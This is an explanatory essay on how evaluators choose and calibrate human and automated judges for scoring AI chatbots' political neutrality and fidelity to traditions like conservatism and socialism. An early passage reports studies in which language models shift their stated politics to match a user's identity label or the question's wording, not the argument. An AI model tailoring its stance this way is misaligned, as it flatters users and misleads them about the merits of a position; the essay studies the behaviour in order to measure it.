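# Choosing experts to judge AI on behalf of a political tradition

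## What political judges are asked to do in AI evaluation

AI evaluation means giving an AI system a set of prompts and scoring its answers. A computer can score answers that are checkable, as in arithmetic or programming. Few political prompts have checkable answers, so evaluators use judges, who read the AI system's answers and score them. Some judges score neutrality, which means not favouring one political side over another. Others score fidelity, which means how well an answer states or applies a political tradition as people inside the tradition would. A tradition here is a long-lived body of ideas with adherents, texts and institutions, such as conservatism, liberalism or socialism. No official body certifies who speaks for these traditions, so evaluators have to choose the judges themselves.

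A political judge may have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is conservative or only uses conservative-sounding phrases. Suppose a user asks what a conservative should think of a bill that would pay parents $300 a month for each child under six. The chatbot replies that a conservative should oppose it because it is a big-government handout that rewards dependency at the expense of hard-working taxpayers. The reply uses conservative vocabulary, but it never mentions the family, which conservatives have long wanted to protect, or considers whether giving parents cash differs from a programme that officials run. Even a conservative who opposes the bill might be unhappy with this answer.

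The suspicion is fair, because language models respond strongly to surface cues. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that replacing one side's preferred terms with the other's moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Building one side's premise into the question moved it by 1.14 points. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs.

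Labelling the user has a similar effect. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a description of the user's political type but no opinion, and every model shifted towards the stance it associated with that type. When a user labelled "Committed Conservatives" argued for a left-leaning position, two of the models moved almost seven points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10, following the label rather than the argument. A model that works this way can produce conservative phrases for any bill.

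### From a prompt to a score

To evaluate the child-payment answer, someone would first write the prompt, along with many others, and set the conditions under which the model replies, such as a word limit. After the model replies, a judge reads each answer against a rubric, a written set of instructions on what to look for, and gives a verdict. The verdict can be a yes or no, a number on a scale, or a preference between two answers. Usually several judges, together called the panel, score the same answers, and the evaluator combines their verdicts by averaging or by majority.

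Human judging is slow, and every new model produces more answers to judge. So the evaluator commonly collects human verdicts on a sample and treats them as correct, calling them gold labels. The evaluator then instructs a language model to score answers as the human judges did, compares its scores with the gold labels, revises the instructions where the two differ, and uses this automated judge to score the remaining answers. This is much cheaper than using human judges throughout. Fu and colleagues' three automated judges made about 738,000 scoring calls for roughly $53, and two of the three were free to use.

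A member of a small panel who marks a hundred answers may be setting the standard for a hundred thousand automated verdicts, including verdicts on models built later. If that person mistakes slogans for conservatism, a well-built automated judge will reproduce the mistake, and comparing its verdicts with the gold labels will show no error.

### Three questions that sound alike

An evaluator could ask a judge whether the child-payment answer is neutral. Jonathan Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a standard for neutrality called "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be the same on each side. An answer that satisfies 80% of liberals and 80% of conservatives meets the equality condition, while one that satisfies 95% and 60% does not,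 although its average is nearly as high.

Neutrality matters for a chatbot with many users, and US procurement rules call for it in AI that federal agencies buy. But it is a poor fit for the child-payment prompt, because the user asked what a conservative should think, so a good answer is one-sided. The rubric in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) penalises one-sided coverage only when the user has not asked for a single side's view. A model could therefore score very well on neutrality and still give a very poor account of conservatism whenever a user asks for one.

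A different question is whether adherents would recognise the answer as their own. An evaluator can check this, at least in principle, by asking them. The best-known version of this idea is the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. Alan Turing had proposed testing a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. In Caplan's test, a person tries to state an opponent's position so well that the opponent's own side cannot tell the statement from one written by a real adherent.

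To apply the test to a chatbot, an evaluator might have conservatives answer a set of prompts and have the model answer the same prompts as a conservative would. Conservative judges then see one answer of each kind and pick the one they think the model wrote. The model passes if the judges are right in about 50 of 100 pairs, which is what guessing would produce, and fails if they are right in 80. However, judges may recognize the model by its prose rather than its politics. The evaluator can reduce this problem by having the same model rewrite the human answers in its own style, provided the rewriting leaves the arguments unchanged.

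Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing the ideological Turing test among the company's goals for Claude, its family of models. It explains the test as describing each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support". This keeps the idea of the original test but doesn't require judges to guess who actually holds the views.

Recognition is a flawed standard because it rewards whatever is familiar. Plenty of conservatives do call welfare bills handouts, so they might well accept the reply about hard-working taxpayers. The standard also shifts as the movement's views change. In a 2026 LessWrong forum post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic of one newspaper's chatbot test observes that most Republicans before Donald Trump proudly cited the evidence that tariffs do harm, while Trump's wing of the party now favours them. Republican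 judges could therefore accept a chatbot's case against tariffs in one decade and reject the same case in the next.

Judges are also asked whether the recommendation follows from the tradition's principles. This question has no answer key, and collecting more opinions would not produce one. Most conservatives would accept both that the family deserves protection and that the state should stay small. Someone who starts from the first principle can argue that conservatives should support the bill because the monthly payment lets parents have the children they want and spend more time with them. But a permanent payment can also be said to turn families into clients of the government, which gives someone who starts from the second principle a reason to oppose the bill. Both are recognisably conservative arguments. To choose between them, a judge would need to rank the two principles, and no text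 settles that ranking for all conservatives. The judge would also need to know how parents would respond to the money, which is a question for economists of any party.

Counting how many conservatives support a bill doesn't settle whether it fits conservative principles. People back bills out of loyalty to a leader or because they stand to gain, and conservatives may not yet have a settled position on a bill that appeared last week. Adherents can also be wrong about what their principles imply, since otherwise the principles wouldn't limit what they could support.

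A judge can still check whether the tradition holds the principles the answer relies on, whether the answer omits a principle that supports the opposite conclusion, whether its conclusion follows, and whether its factual claims are true. Teachers routinely mark essays this way. Even a judge who would vote against the bill would give the slogan-filled reply a low mark on these criteria. But the gold labels for this question are the considered opinions of the judges the evaluator picked, and another panel could reasonably have produced different ones.

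### Who does the judging now

At OpenAI and Anthropic, models do most of the judging. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scored answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. To check the scores, OpenAI used reference answers it had created to illustrate the objectivity required by its own rulebook for model behaviour.

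OpenAI mentions no outside political experts in its account, though it may have consulted some. The standard of correctness came from inside the company. The automated judge was one of the four models under test, so it marked its own answers. The two GPT-5 models came out about 30% less biased than their predecessors. That result may still be right, but the published figures include no independent political judgement against which a reader could check it.

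Anthropic's method uses 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for the case for a Democratic healthcare policy and the other for the Republican equivalent. The judge compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring in place of human raters and gave itself 94% for even-handedness, slightly less than it gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%). Meta's Llama 4 came last with 66%. Anthropic also scored refusals and the acknowledgement of opposing perspectives. None of these measures involves adherents judging whether they recognise their own views in the replies, so the evaluation does not test for its stated goal of passing the ideological Turing test.

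Anthropic checked one automated judge against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human judges in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic correctly concludes that models are the more consistent raters, but two models can agree because they miss the same things. Models can also disagree about what even-handedness means, and adding more automated judges will not resolve that. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports, for example, that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but failed to do what the prompt had asked.

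In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), a Claude model again scored the 1,350 pairs, and Mythos 5.1 reached 98.3%. The card also describes Anthropic's internal policy experts reading conversations about self-harm and noting what the scores had missed. The section on political bias describes no such reading by anyone inside or outside the company.

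In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions, and a reporter judged whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The results below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
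|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya's place in the table is surprising because Gab advertises it as a model with conservative principles. But the table depends on what the Post counted as a right-leaning argument. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and the Post scored "yes" as the right-wing side. The LessWrong critic objects that most Republicans would reject that answer, as they would reject banning labour unions. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and this counted towards its reputation for balance, though a conservative judge might well have called the argument a slur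 on conservatives.

The critic then reran the test on two of the models. Under the Post's own instructions, which included a 30-word limit, GPT-5.5's results were similar to those the newspaper had reported. Without the word limit, its share of left-only answers fell to 62%, and without any of the special instructions, to 34%. The critic next dropped the fringe questions, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5's share then fell to 15.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell to zero. This last step introduces recognition indirectly, since it uses what adherents actually believe to decide which positions are theirs.

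In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the automated judge, matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers. This is an excellent result for a check on the automated judge, but it has no bearing on whether conquest is a conservative position, because the labels were based on the assumption that it was.

Academic studies often use judges who are easy to recruit. To test whether their three automated judges placed answers on the American left-right spectrum as people would, Fu and colleagues recruited three unpaid volunteers from their own research laboratory in Taiwan, none of whom had worked on the study. The volunteers received a one-sentence instruction and three worked samples, then rated 100 answers from −3 for extreme left to +3 for extreme right. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the automated judges' average scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is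 none. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.73.

Fu and colleagues chose the condition in which their automated judges agreed least, so the check was a hard one. They were mainly interested in how far a model's answers shift when the user changes, and a rough instrument can still detect a large shift. It is odd, though, that they gave the harder task, placing a free-form answer on the American political spectrum, to the laboratory volunteers. For the simpler task of picking the more left-leaning of two prepared responses, they hired workers based in the United States and admitted only those who scored above 90% on a pretest. Both tasks concern which way a text leans, so neither tests whether a right-leaning answer represents conservatism well.

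Some evaluations use larger and more deliberately chosen groups of judges. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans rate the answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The company Forum AI has published an evaluation that relies on an expert panel.

### Measuring agreement between judges

Whoever the judges are, an evaluator needs to know how far they agree, and a plain percentage can mislead. If nearly every answer is acceptable, two judges who tick "acceptable" without reading will agree nearly all the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic in the social sciences, corrects for this:

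alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how much the judges would disagree if the same verdicts were assigned to the answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two judges mark ten answers as faithful or unfaithful to conservatism. They agree that six are faithful and two are unfaithful, but split on the other two. Observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20. Together they gave 20 verdicts, 14 "faithful" and 6 "unfaithful". The chance that two of those verdicts drawn at random differ is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.55.

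If the judges still split on two answers but call the other eight all faithful, they agree on 80% of the answers, as before. The verdicts are now 18 faithful to 2 unfaithful, so expected disagreement drops to about 0.19 and alpha falls just below zero. These judges have given no evidence that they can tell a faithful answer from an unfaithful one.

Anthropic's 92% and 85% are plain percentages, with no correction for chance agreement. If two judges each passed 95% of pairs at random, they would agree on about 90% of them, so figures of this size are hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs passed. A correlation can be perfect even if two judges never agree. This happens if one places every answer three points further to the right than the other. Fu and colleagues report no figure for agreement among their three volunteers, so the 0.626 could reflect a weak automated judge or volunteers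 who disagreed about what leans right.

Alpha can also fall because judges come from different strands of a tradition, even if they all judge well. This limit matters most for the question about principles. Three free-market conservatives might agree almost perfectly that a good conservative answer opposes the child payment. Replacing one of them with a conservative who cares mainly about the family will lower alpha.

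## Deciding what the judge represents and where the tradition's boundaries lie

Before approaching anyone, the evaluator has to decide why a judge's verdict should count and how far the tradition extends. For example, a free-market conservative and one who cares mainly about the family may or may not belong on the same panel, depending on what the evaluator wants their verdicts to show.

### Representative, specialist and neutral judges

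A representative judge's verdict counts because adherents accept that person as speaking for them. A tenants' organiser whom other socialists routinely choose to argue their case would qualify, even without having read Marx. When the organiser says an answer isn't socialist, the evaluator learns something about what socialists will accept.

Such judges tend to mistake their own part of a movement for the whole. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin gives an example from the American civil rights movement. Many people saw the Southern Christian Leadership Conference as representing Black southerners in general. But according to Barbara Ransby, whom Salkin quotes, its founders cared mainly about voting and dignified treatment in public places, while many sharecroppers could barely afford bus fare even after the buses were desegregated. Representative judges also care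 how the movement looks, so they may mark down an accurate answer that mentions an episode adherents would rather forget.

A specialist judge's verdict counts because of their knowledge of the tradition, whatever their own politics, so a conservative historian could be a specialist judge of socialism. Specialists usually go wrong by confusing a tradition with its best books. The political theorist Michael Freeden (2023), in *Ideology*, calls John Stuart Mill largely unrepresentative of nineteenth-century liberalism, though he ranks Mill's philosophy among its most profound statements. He makes a similar complaint about Marx and Engels, who wrote in the name of the working class but rarely worked with the ideas circulating in it. Freeden calls the scholar's mind "necessary but insufficient". A specialist who has spent years studying Mill may reject an answer that nearly every living liberal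 would accept.

A neutral judge assesses fairness between political traditions. Such a judge may mark down any answer that takes a side, even when the user asked for one side's view, and has no reason to object if a chatbot caricatures socialism and conservatism with equal contempt.

The same person can qualify on more than one ground, as a socialist who teaches the history of socialism does. The evaluator can settle which role the person is filling by asking what would prove a verdict wrong. A representative judge's verdict is wrong if most adherents reject it. Texts and historical records can show that a specialist's verdict is wrong. A neutral judge's verdict is in doubt if it changes when only the parties in the prompt are swapped.

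### Speaking for people who did not choose you

Specialists don't fully control whether they represent conservatives, even if they mean only to report what conservatives think. Salkin studies informal political representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group on public matters although no election or formal procedure selected them. In one of her examples, a neighbour goes to a council meeting to make a personal complaint. If the councillors take it as the neighbourhood's complaint, they have made the neighbour the neighbourhood's representative.

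Salkin lists four things an audience can do to confer the role: attribute the person's statements to the group, treat the person as a credible source on what the group wants, rely on what the person says about it, or invite the person to stand in for it. An evaluator who hires three scholars of conservatism and announces that "conservatives" approved 80% of a model's answers has done at least the first three. A disclaimer may not help much. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others still treat as spokespersons even though neither they nor the group accept the role and they keep protesting.

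Every evaluator who reports verdicts under a tradition's name needs a standard for speaking on behalf of others. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the classic modern treatment, defines representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, quotes this definition to criticise it, but evaluators can use its second half as a test by asking a candidate to describe a time when adherents' objections changed the candidate's mind about what the tradition holds. Someone who can't think of one may be an excellent advocate but is probably a poor representative judge. The first half suits a member of parliament, who should advance constituents' interests, but it doesn't suit scoring, because a judge who tried to advance conservatism's interests would give high marks to whatever helped the cause.

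Saward objects that Pitkin takes the represented group as given, as if anyone could simply read off its interests. On his account, people who claim to represent a group also offer a picture of it, and the picture is always selective. He analyses such a claim into five parts. In an AI evaluation they would be:

- the maker of the claim, here the evaluator
- the subject whom the maker puts forward, here the judge
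- the object for which the subject stands, here conservatives as the evaluator pictures them
- the referent, here the actual conservatives
- the audience, here whoever reads the results

For an evaluator, the most important distinction is between the object, which is the group as the evaluator pictures it, and the referent, which is the actual people. If the evaluator pictures conservatives as people who read policy journals, a judge can fit that picture perfectly and still be a poor guide to the people who vote for conservative parties.

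Elections test how politicians portray the public. Saward recalls that Michael Howard, who led Britain's Conservative Party into the 2005 election, portrayed the British as deeply concerned about immigration, and that the vote did not bear this out. No election tests a panel of AI judges, so the evaluator has to give people another way to respond. People can always ask by what right someone claims to represent them, which Saward calls "reading back." Conservatives outside the panel should be able to find out what judges said in their name and object to someone who will act on the objection. The evaluator should therefore at least publish the rubric, a sample of answers with their verdicts, and the judges' backgrounds, and later report what the objections changed.

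Objections alone do not show that a claim was bad, since somebody will object to almost anything. Saward's later summary of his argument, *Making Representations*, says that acceptance by an appropriate constituency can, under certain conditions, give a claim some democratic legitimacy. The evaluator must still say which constituency is appropriate. *Making representations*, a commentary on his work, raises a related difficulty: if the people making claims help create the group they describe, it is unclear what anyone could check the description against. An evaluator can at least avoid the worst version of this problem by seeking objections from adherents whom neither the evaluator nor the judges picked.

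Linda Martín Alcoff's *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) is particularly concerned with academics, whose posts authorise them to develop theories about other people's needs and goals. She asks whether that authority is legitimate, especially when those people are unlike them or less privileged. In a passage that Saward quotes, Alcoff argues that speaking about people, like speaking for them, involves constructing an account of who they are. This weakens a scholar's claim to be only reporting. A British historian may think the established church is central to conservatism while an American colleague hardly considers it, and each could sincerely describe their view as a finding. The evaluator can ask specialists to write down their politics, country and field before scoring, and what these might lead them to miss. A judge from a different background can then mark some of the same answers.

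Salkin's own test is the most demanding, and she applies it to the audience. On her view, an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only if it has concluded that four conditions hold:

1. It is reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group in this setting.
2. The person is willing.
3. The group has authorised the person, or would.
4. Either there is no standing presumption against treating the person this way, or something has rebutted it.

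Salkin admits that these conditions are hard to meet. The first rules out general eminence as a qualification, since someone may know socialist foreign policy well but know little about socialist housing policy. The second requires more than a signed contract, because a judge who agreed to mark a hundred answers has not agreed to be presented as the "socialist view" in a press release, or to supply the gold labels for an automated judge that will still be running in three years. The third is the hardest, since nobody can poll all socialists about a candidate. But the condition is only that they "would authorise" the candidate, and the evaluator can estimate this by describing the candidate to socialists of several kinds and asking whether they would object.

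Much of Salkin's theory concerns oppressed and marginalised groups, which may have nobody else to speak for them. Conservatives have senators to speak for them, so a bad panel threatens them less than a bad spokesperson threatens people without a vote, and an evaluator need not adopt all the duties Salkin sets out. But she also observes that a legislature has a fixed number of seats, while a group can have any number of informal representatives, who compete and correct one another. This point fully applies to an evaluator who appoints a panel of three, because doing so fixes the number of representatives, as in a legislature.

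Salkin also describes cases where an outsider may be the better choice, such as when members would face serious harm if they revealed that they belonged to the group. A conservative whose workplace is hostile to conservatives might have this reason to stay off a public panel. The evaluator could instead publish the judge's background but not their name, though this makes it harder for other conservatives to say whether they accept the judge.

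### Why the boundary stays in dispute

Asking whether socialists accept a judge requires some idea of who counts as a socialist. Socialists themselves disagree about this, and philosophers have tried to explain why such disagreements last.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie imagined a championship with no points and no official judges. The teams play a game like skittles, and whichever team plays best is the champion. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others might prize height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters sincerely call it the champion. They can't settle the matter by counting, because they disagree about what makes bowling good. Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" are contested in much the same way.

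Gallie calls a concept essentially contested only if people use it to praise some achievement, the achievement has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what the achievement looks like. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the word and have some appreciation of their criteria. Socialism fits fairly well. Socialists value equality, common ownership and workers' control of their workplaces, and a socialist who puts equality first can reach a different policy from one who puts control first. The fit is loosest on praise, because some people use "socialist" as a compliment and others as an insult. The dispute that matters for judging fidelity is the one among people who want to be called socialists, and a politician who uses the word as an insult is not part of it.

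Gallie holds that no general principle can settle which side uses an essentially contested concept best, but that people can recognise the force of an argument that doesn't convert them. A judge who puts workers' control first can therefore say that an answer based on equality is a good socialist argument with the wrong conclusion. The rubric should let judges rate the argument and its conclusion separately, because a single mark for fidelity will mix the two.

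Freeden explains such disagreements by how people arrange their ideas. Times Higher Education's *Rooms with shifting views* (1998), a review of his *Ideologies and Political Theory*, summarises his thesis that ideologies combine core, adjacent and peripheral concepts, which take their meaning from their neighbours. Liberals, for example, disagree about what liberty is and so reach different views of what government should do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On the negative conception that Isaiah Berlin defended, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them, which is a reason to distrust a cap on rents. A liberal who thinks that freedom also requires the means to use it might support the cap, also on grounds of liberty.

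An evaluator can use this scheme. The core of socialism would probably include equality and some form of common control over the economy, with public housing next to the core and rent caps at the periphery. An answer that opposes rent caps could then still be socialist, but it would take a strong argument to count one that gives equality no weight. Other people would place some of these ideas differently, and the placements change over time. Freeden describes the elements of an ideology gaining and losing importance relative to one another, and thinks that ideas now cross the old boundaries between ideologies more easily. Because of these changes, the evaluator should date the list.

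Some scholars doubt that any list of core concepts can define liberalism. Ivison, in *Research handbook on liberalism*, considers the usual candidates, including individual freedom, markets, toleration and rights, and concludes that no single concept or cluster can easily define its essence. In *What Is Liberalism?*, the historian of political thought Duncan Bell distinguishes three kinds of answer that people often confuse: prescriptive answers recommend a version of liberalism, comprehensive answers try to cover everything it has been, and explanatory answers account for how it came to be that way. He rejects two common methods, stipulating a definition and extracting one from a canon of great authors. His own comprehensive answer is that liberalism is the sum of the arguments that people have classified as liberal and that other self-proclaimed liberals have recognised as liberal, across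 time and place.

Panel judges asked whether an answer is "faithful" to liberalism need to know whether to interpret the tradition comprehensively or prescriptively, in Bell's terms. A judge working comprehensively should accept an answer that draws on any well-recognised strand of liberalism, while one working prescriptively will accept only the strand they think best and regard the others as mistaken. Without instructions on which approach to take, two careful judges could disagree on half the answers.

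### If nobody draws the line, can anyone claim the label?

An evaluator might reasonably object that fidelity to a tradition cannot be tested if the tradition has no agreed boundary. If socialists may rank their principles in any order, and no list of core concepts is final, then anyone can call any policy socialist, just as the Nazis put the word in their party's name.

Bell would answer that claiming the label isn't enough, because others who already use it must recognise the claim. German socialists did not recognise the Nazis as socialists, and the Nazis banned socialist parties and imprisoned many of their members. Freeden's scheme also excludes the Nazis, because equality is a core concept of socialism and a doctrine of racial hierarchy leaves no place for it.

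Gallie considers a version of this complaint, that his teams are playing different games under one name and would stop quarrelling if somebody pointed this out. He replies that the teams contest the same championship only if their styles all descend from an exemplar, a past team or line of teams whose play every side accepts as the way to play. For democracy, the exemplar is a long history of demands, revolts and reforms against inequality. A newcomer who claims to be democratic has to show descent from that history, not just use the word. Gallie also requires that the competition plausibly help keep the original achievement alive, and he admits that for democracy it may only inflame conflict.

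These replies deal with impostors but do less well with marginal cases, where some socialists recognise a claimant and others don't. Bell's criterion is also circular, because the evaluator must already know who the liberals are to know whose recognition counts. This matters little near the centre of a tradition, where everyone can agree on a few uncontroversial members and work outwards, but near the edge the choice of starting members may decide the result. Recognition can also come too late for an evaluator who has to score answers now. Freeden notes, for example, that people anachronistically hailed John Locke as the father of liberalism.

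I would not expect any theory to remove this problem, but an evaluation doesn't need a permanent border.

The evaluator can stipulate a definition of the tradition for a single test and say so. Bell rejects stipulation as an account of what liberalism is, but "faithful to socialism as defined in this rubric" is a narrower claim, and readers can see what the definition leaves out.

The rubric can also let judges mark an answer "disputed", rather than "faithful" or "unfaithful", when they would reject it themselves but can name a strand of the tradition that would accept it. Suppose a panel marks 200 answers and finds 150 faithful, 20 unfaithful and 30 disputed. The model's score is 75% if disputed answers count against it and 90% if they count in its favour. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much the score depends on where the tradition's boundary lies.

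### A housing shortage and three judges

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what socialism implies for the housing shortage in a large city. The chatbot replies that homes are for living in, not for profit, so the city should build on public land, rent out the flats at cost and cap private rents. It adds that the cap will bring more flats onto the market, that Friedrich Engels proposed this programme in the nineteenth century, and that socialists have agreed on it ever since.

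A historian of socialism, serving as a specialist judge, would object to the chatbot's mention of Engels. In *The Housing Question* (1872–73), Engels attacked reformers who hoped to solve the shortage while leaving capitalism in place. The historian would also reject the claim of lasting agreement, since some socialists have preferred co-operatives to public landlords. But the programme is well grounded in socialist practice, since Vienna's socialist city government built about 60,000 flats between the world wars. The opening premise is sound too. Gallie contrasts a liberal idea of social justice, in which people receive what they merit, with a socialist one, in which people co-operate to provide the necessities of life and share them among all who co-operate. The chatbot's answer clearly fits the socialist idea, though Gallie thinks that any morality worth the name contains both.

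An active socialist serving as a representative judge would check whether other socialists would accept the answer as theirs. This judge might never notice the mistake about Engels, but might object that the answer presents tenants only as people who receive flats, and that nobody in the local movement would leave out tenants' say in running them. The judge might also accept the claim that rent caps bring more flats onto the market, because it is on the campaign's leaflets.

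The neutral judge needs a second answer for comparison. The chatbot might also be asked what conservatism implies for the same shortage. It might recommend looser planning rules and then spend a paragraph on the objections, though its answer about socialism contained none. The neutral judge would rightly mark the pair down for this difference, even if each answer were faithful to its tradition.

The effect of a rent cap, like that of the child payment, is a question for economists, and many of them expect a cap to reduce the supply of flats.

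If the historian gives the answer 2 out of 5, the active socialist 5 and the neutral judge 2, the average is 3. Another answer that gets 3 from each of them has the same average and quite different faults. The evaluator should therefore report the three scores separately. For a test of fidelity alone, the neutral judge can be left out, and a recruiter could work from a specification like this:

To score answers about what socialism implies for housing policy, an evaluator should recruit six judges who know both the tradition and the housing debate. Three should be specialists chosen for their knowledge of socialist thought and history, whatever their own politics. The other three should be representatives whom active socialists from more than one strand would accept as speaking for them. For this test, an answer is socialist if it rests on arguments that self-described socialists have widely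 recognised as socialist, including arguments the judge personally rejects. Judges mark each answer faithful, unfaithful or disputed, and name the strand that would accept a disputed answer. They do not score fairness between parties or the economics of rents. Before candidates agree to take part, the evaluator should tell them that it will publish their verdicts and use them to build an automated judge, and should ask them to declare their politics, country and field. The evaluator should report the specialists' and representatives' results separately, list the strands that have no judge, and attribute the results to these six people, never to "socialists". It should also give socialists outside the panel a month to object before the scores become final, and publish what their objections changed.

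## Choosing by credential: academic specialists and think-tank staff

The housing specification calls for three specialists and three representatives but doesn't name them. Many evaluators will look first in university departments and think tanks, which list their staff publicly and have already checked that those people know something. But a university appoints a historian of socialism to do original research, and a think tank hires a housing analyst to influence policy, so neither employer was selecting for the ability to recognise a faithful answer.

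### Knowing a tradition without belonging to it

Many scholars of socialism are not socialists. They can judge a socialist answer only if outsiders can learn how a group thinks. In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2015) argue that outsiders can. They call this ability interactional expertise, which means fluency in the language of a practice. Practitioners normally have this fluency as well as the ability to do the work. People who have only the fluency are "special interactional experts", such as sociologists of science, specialist journalists and sports coaches who never played.

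Collins is his own best example. In the mid-1990s he began spending long periods with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project with detectors four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down far enough, and that the greater length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins could not have built any part of the machine, but he found a weak point in this argument. He asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector, which the large machines would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could add noise of its own, though he regarded this as a technical nuisance and not a fundamental problem.

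After nearly a decade among the physicists, he passed as one of them in an imitation game, in which judges compared his written answers with a real physicist's. It helped that the rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. The game is close to the ideological Turing test, and an evaluator could use it to test candidate judges, for example by asking socialists to tell a non-socialist historian's answers from those of real socialists.

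Collins and Evans do not make passing such a game a condition of expertise, and they accept that it may set an impossibly high standard. They suggest that people who claim the expertise should at least ask themselves what kind of question they could not answer. An evaluator can usefully ask candidates the same thing in an interview. If a scholar of socialism replies "anything about how a union branch decides to strike", the evaluator knows to give prompts on that topic to somebody else.

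People acquire this fluency mainly by talking with the group. In *Experiments with Interactional Expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) found that colour-blind people could pass as having normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as having it. This is probably because colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk about colour, whereas few people spend much time with those who have perfect pitch. Collins and Evans also suspect that the fluency fades without regular contact, and warn that a clear explanation can make readers think they have understood when they have not.

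Many scholars know a tradition mostly from its texts and may not know which arguments today's adherents find embarrassing. The evaluator should therefore ask candidates when they last spent time with adherents, as well as what they have published.

Fluency does not give someone the right to decide what the group should think. Collins concluded that his own fluency did not entitle him to make technical contributions to the physics, for the social reason that he took part as an analyst and Barish as a scientist. Similarly, a conservative who studies socialism may correctly report that socialists would accept both council housing and co-operatives. If the rubric then requires a judgement about which of the two socialism should prefer, the scholar can set out the arguments but has no better claim to choose than any other outsider.

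The analogy with physics is also imperfect because gravitational-wave physicists form a small community who mostly talk to each other, while a political tradition has several communities that may hardly talk to one another. Someone can be fluent in the conservatism of economics seminars and still struggle to follow parents campaigning over a school curriculum. A reviewer in American Scientist objects that Collins and Evans treat expertise too much as an individual ability and neglect the institutions in which people hold it. A university, for example, affects which adherents its professors meet.

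### The politics of university faculties

The best-known American figures come from a 2006 survey of 1,417 professors by the sociologists Neil Gross and Solon Simmons. About 44% called themselves liberal, 47% moderate and 9% conservative. The moderates included everyone who chose "slightly liberal" or "slightly conservative". Counting those people with the side they lean towards gives 62% liberal and 20% conservative, which lowers the ratio of liberals to conservatives from almost five to one to about three to one.

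Voter registration is more lopsided. In 2016 Mitchell Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein looked up 7,243 professors of economics, history, journalism, law and psychology at 40 leading American universities. They found 3,623 registered Democrats and 314 registered Republicans, a ratio of 11.5 to 1. The ratio was 4.5 to 1 in economics and 33.5 to 1 in history. The remaining 3,306 professors, nearly half of the sample, were not registered with either party or did not appear in the records. Registration is also a poor guide to tradition, since a registered Democrat may be a socialist, a liberal or a conservative who registered to vote in the local primary.

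Neither study measures how well professors understand conservatism. A specialist's own politics are not supposed to matter, and a liberal historian may be the best available judge of whether a chatbot has misread Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer whom many conservatives treat as a founder. The figures still matter because fluency in a tradition depends on contact with people who hold it. A historian in a department with 33 Democrats for every Republican can easily go a year without hearing a colleague make a conservative argument in earnest. A historian of socialism is less likely to lack colleagues who argue for socialism in earnest.

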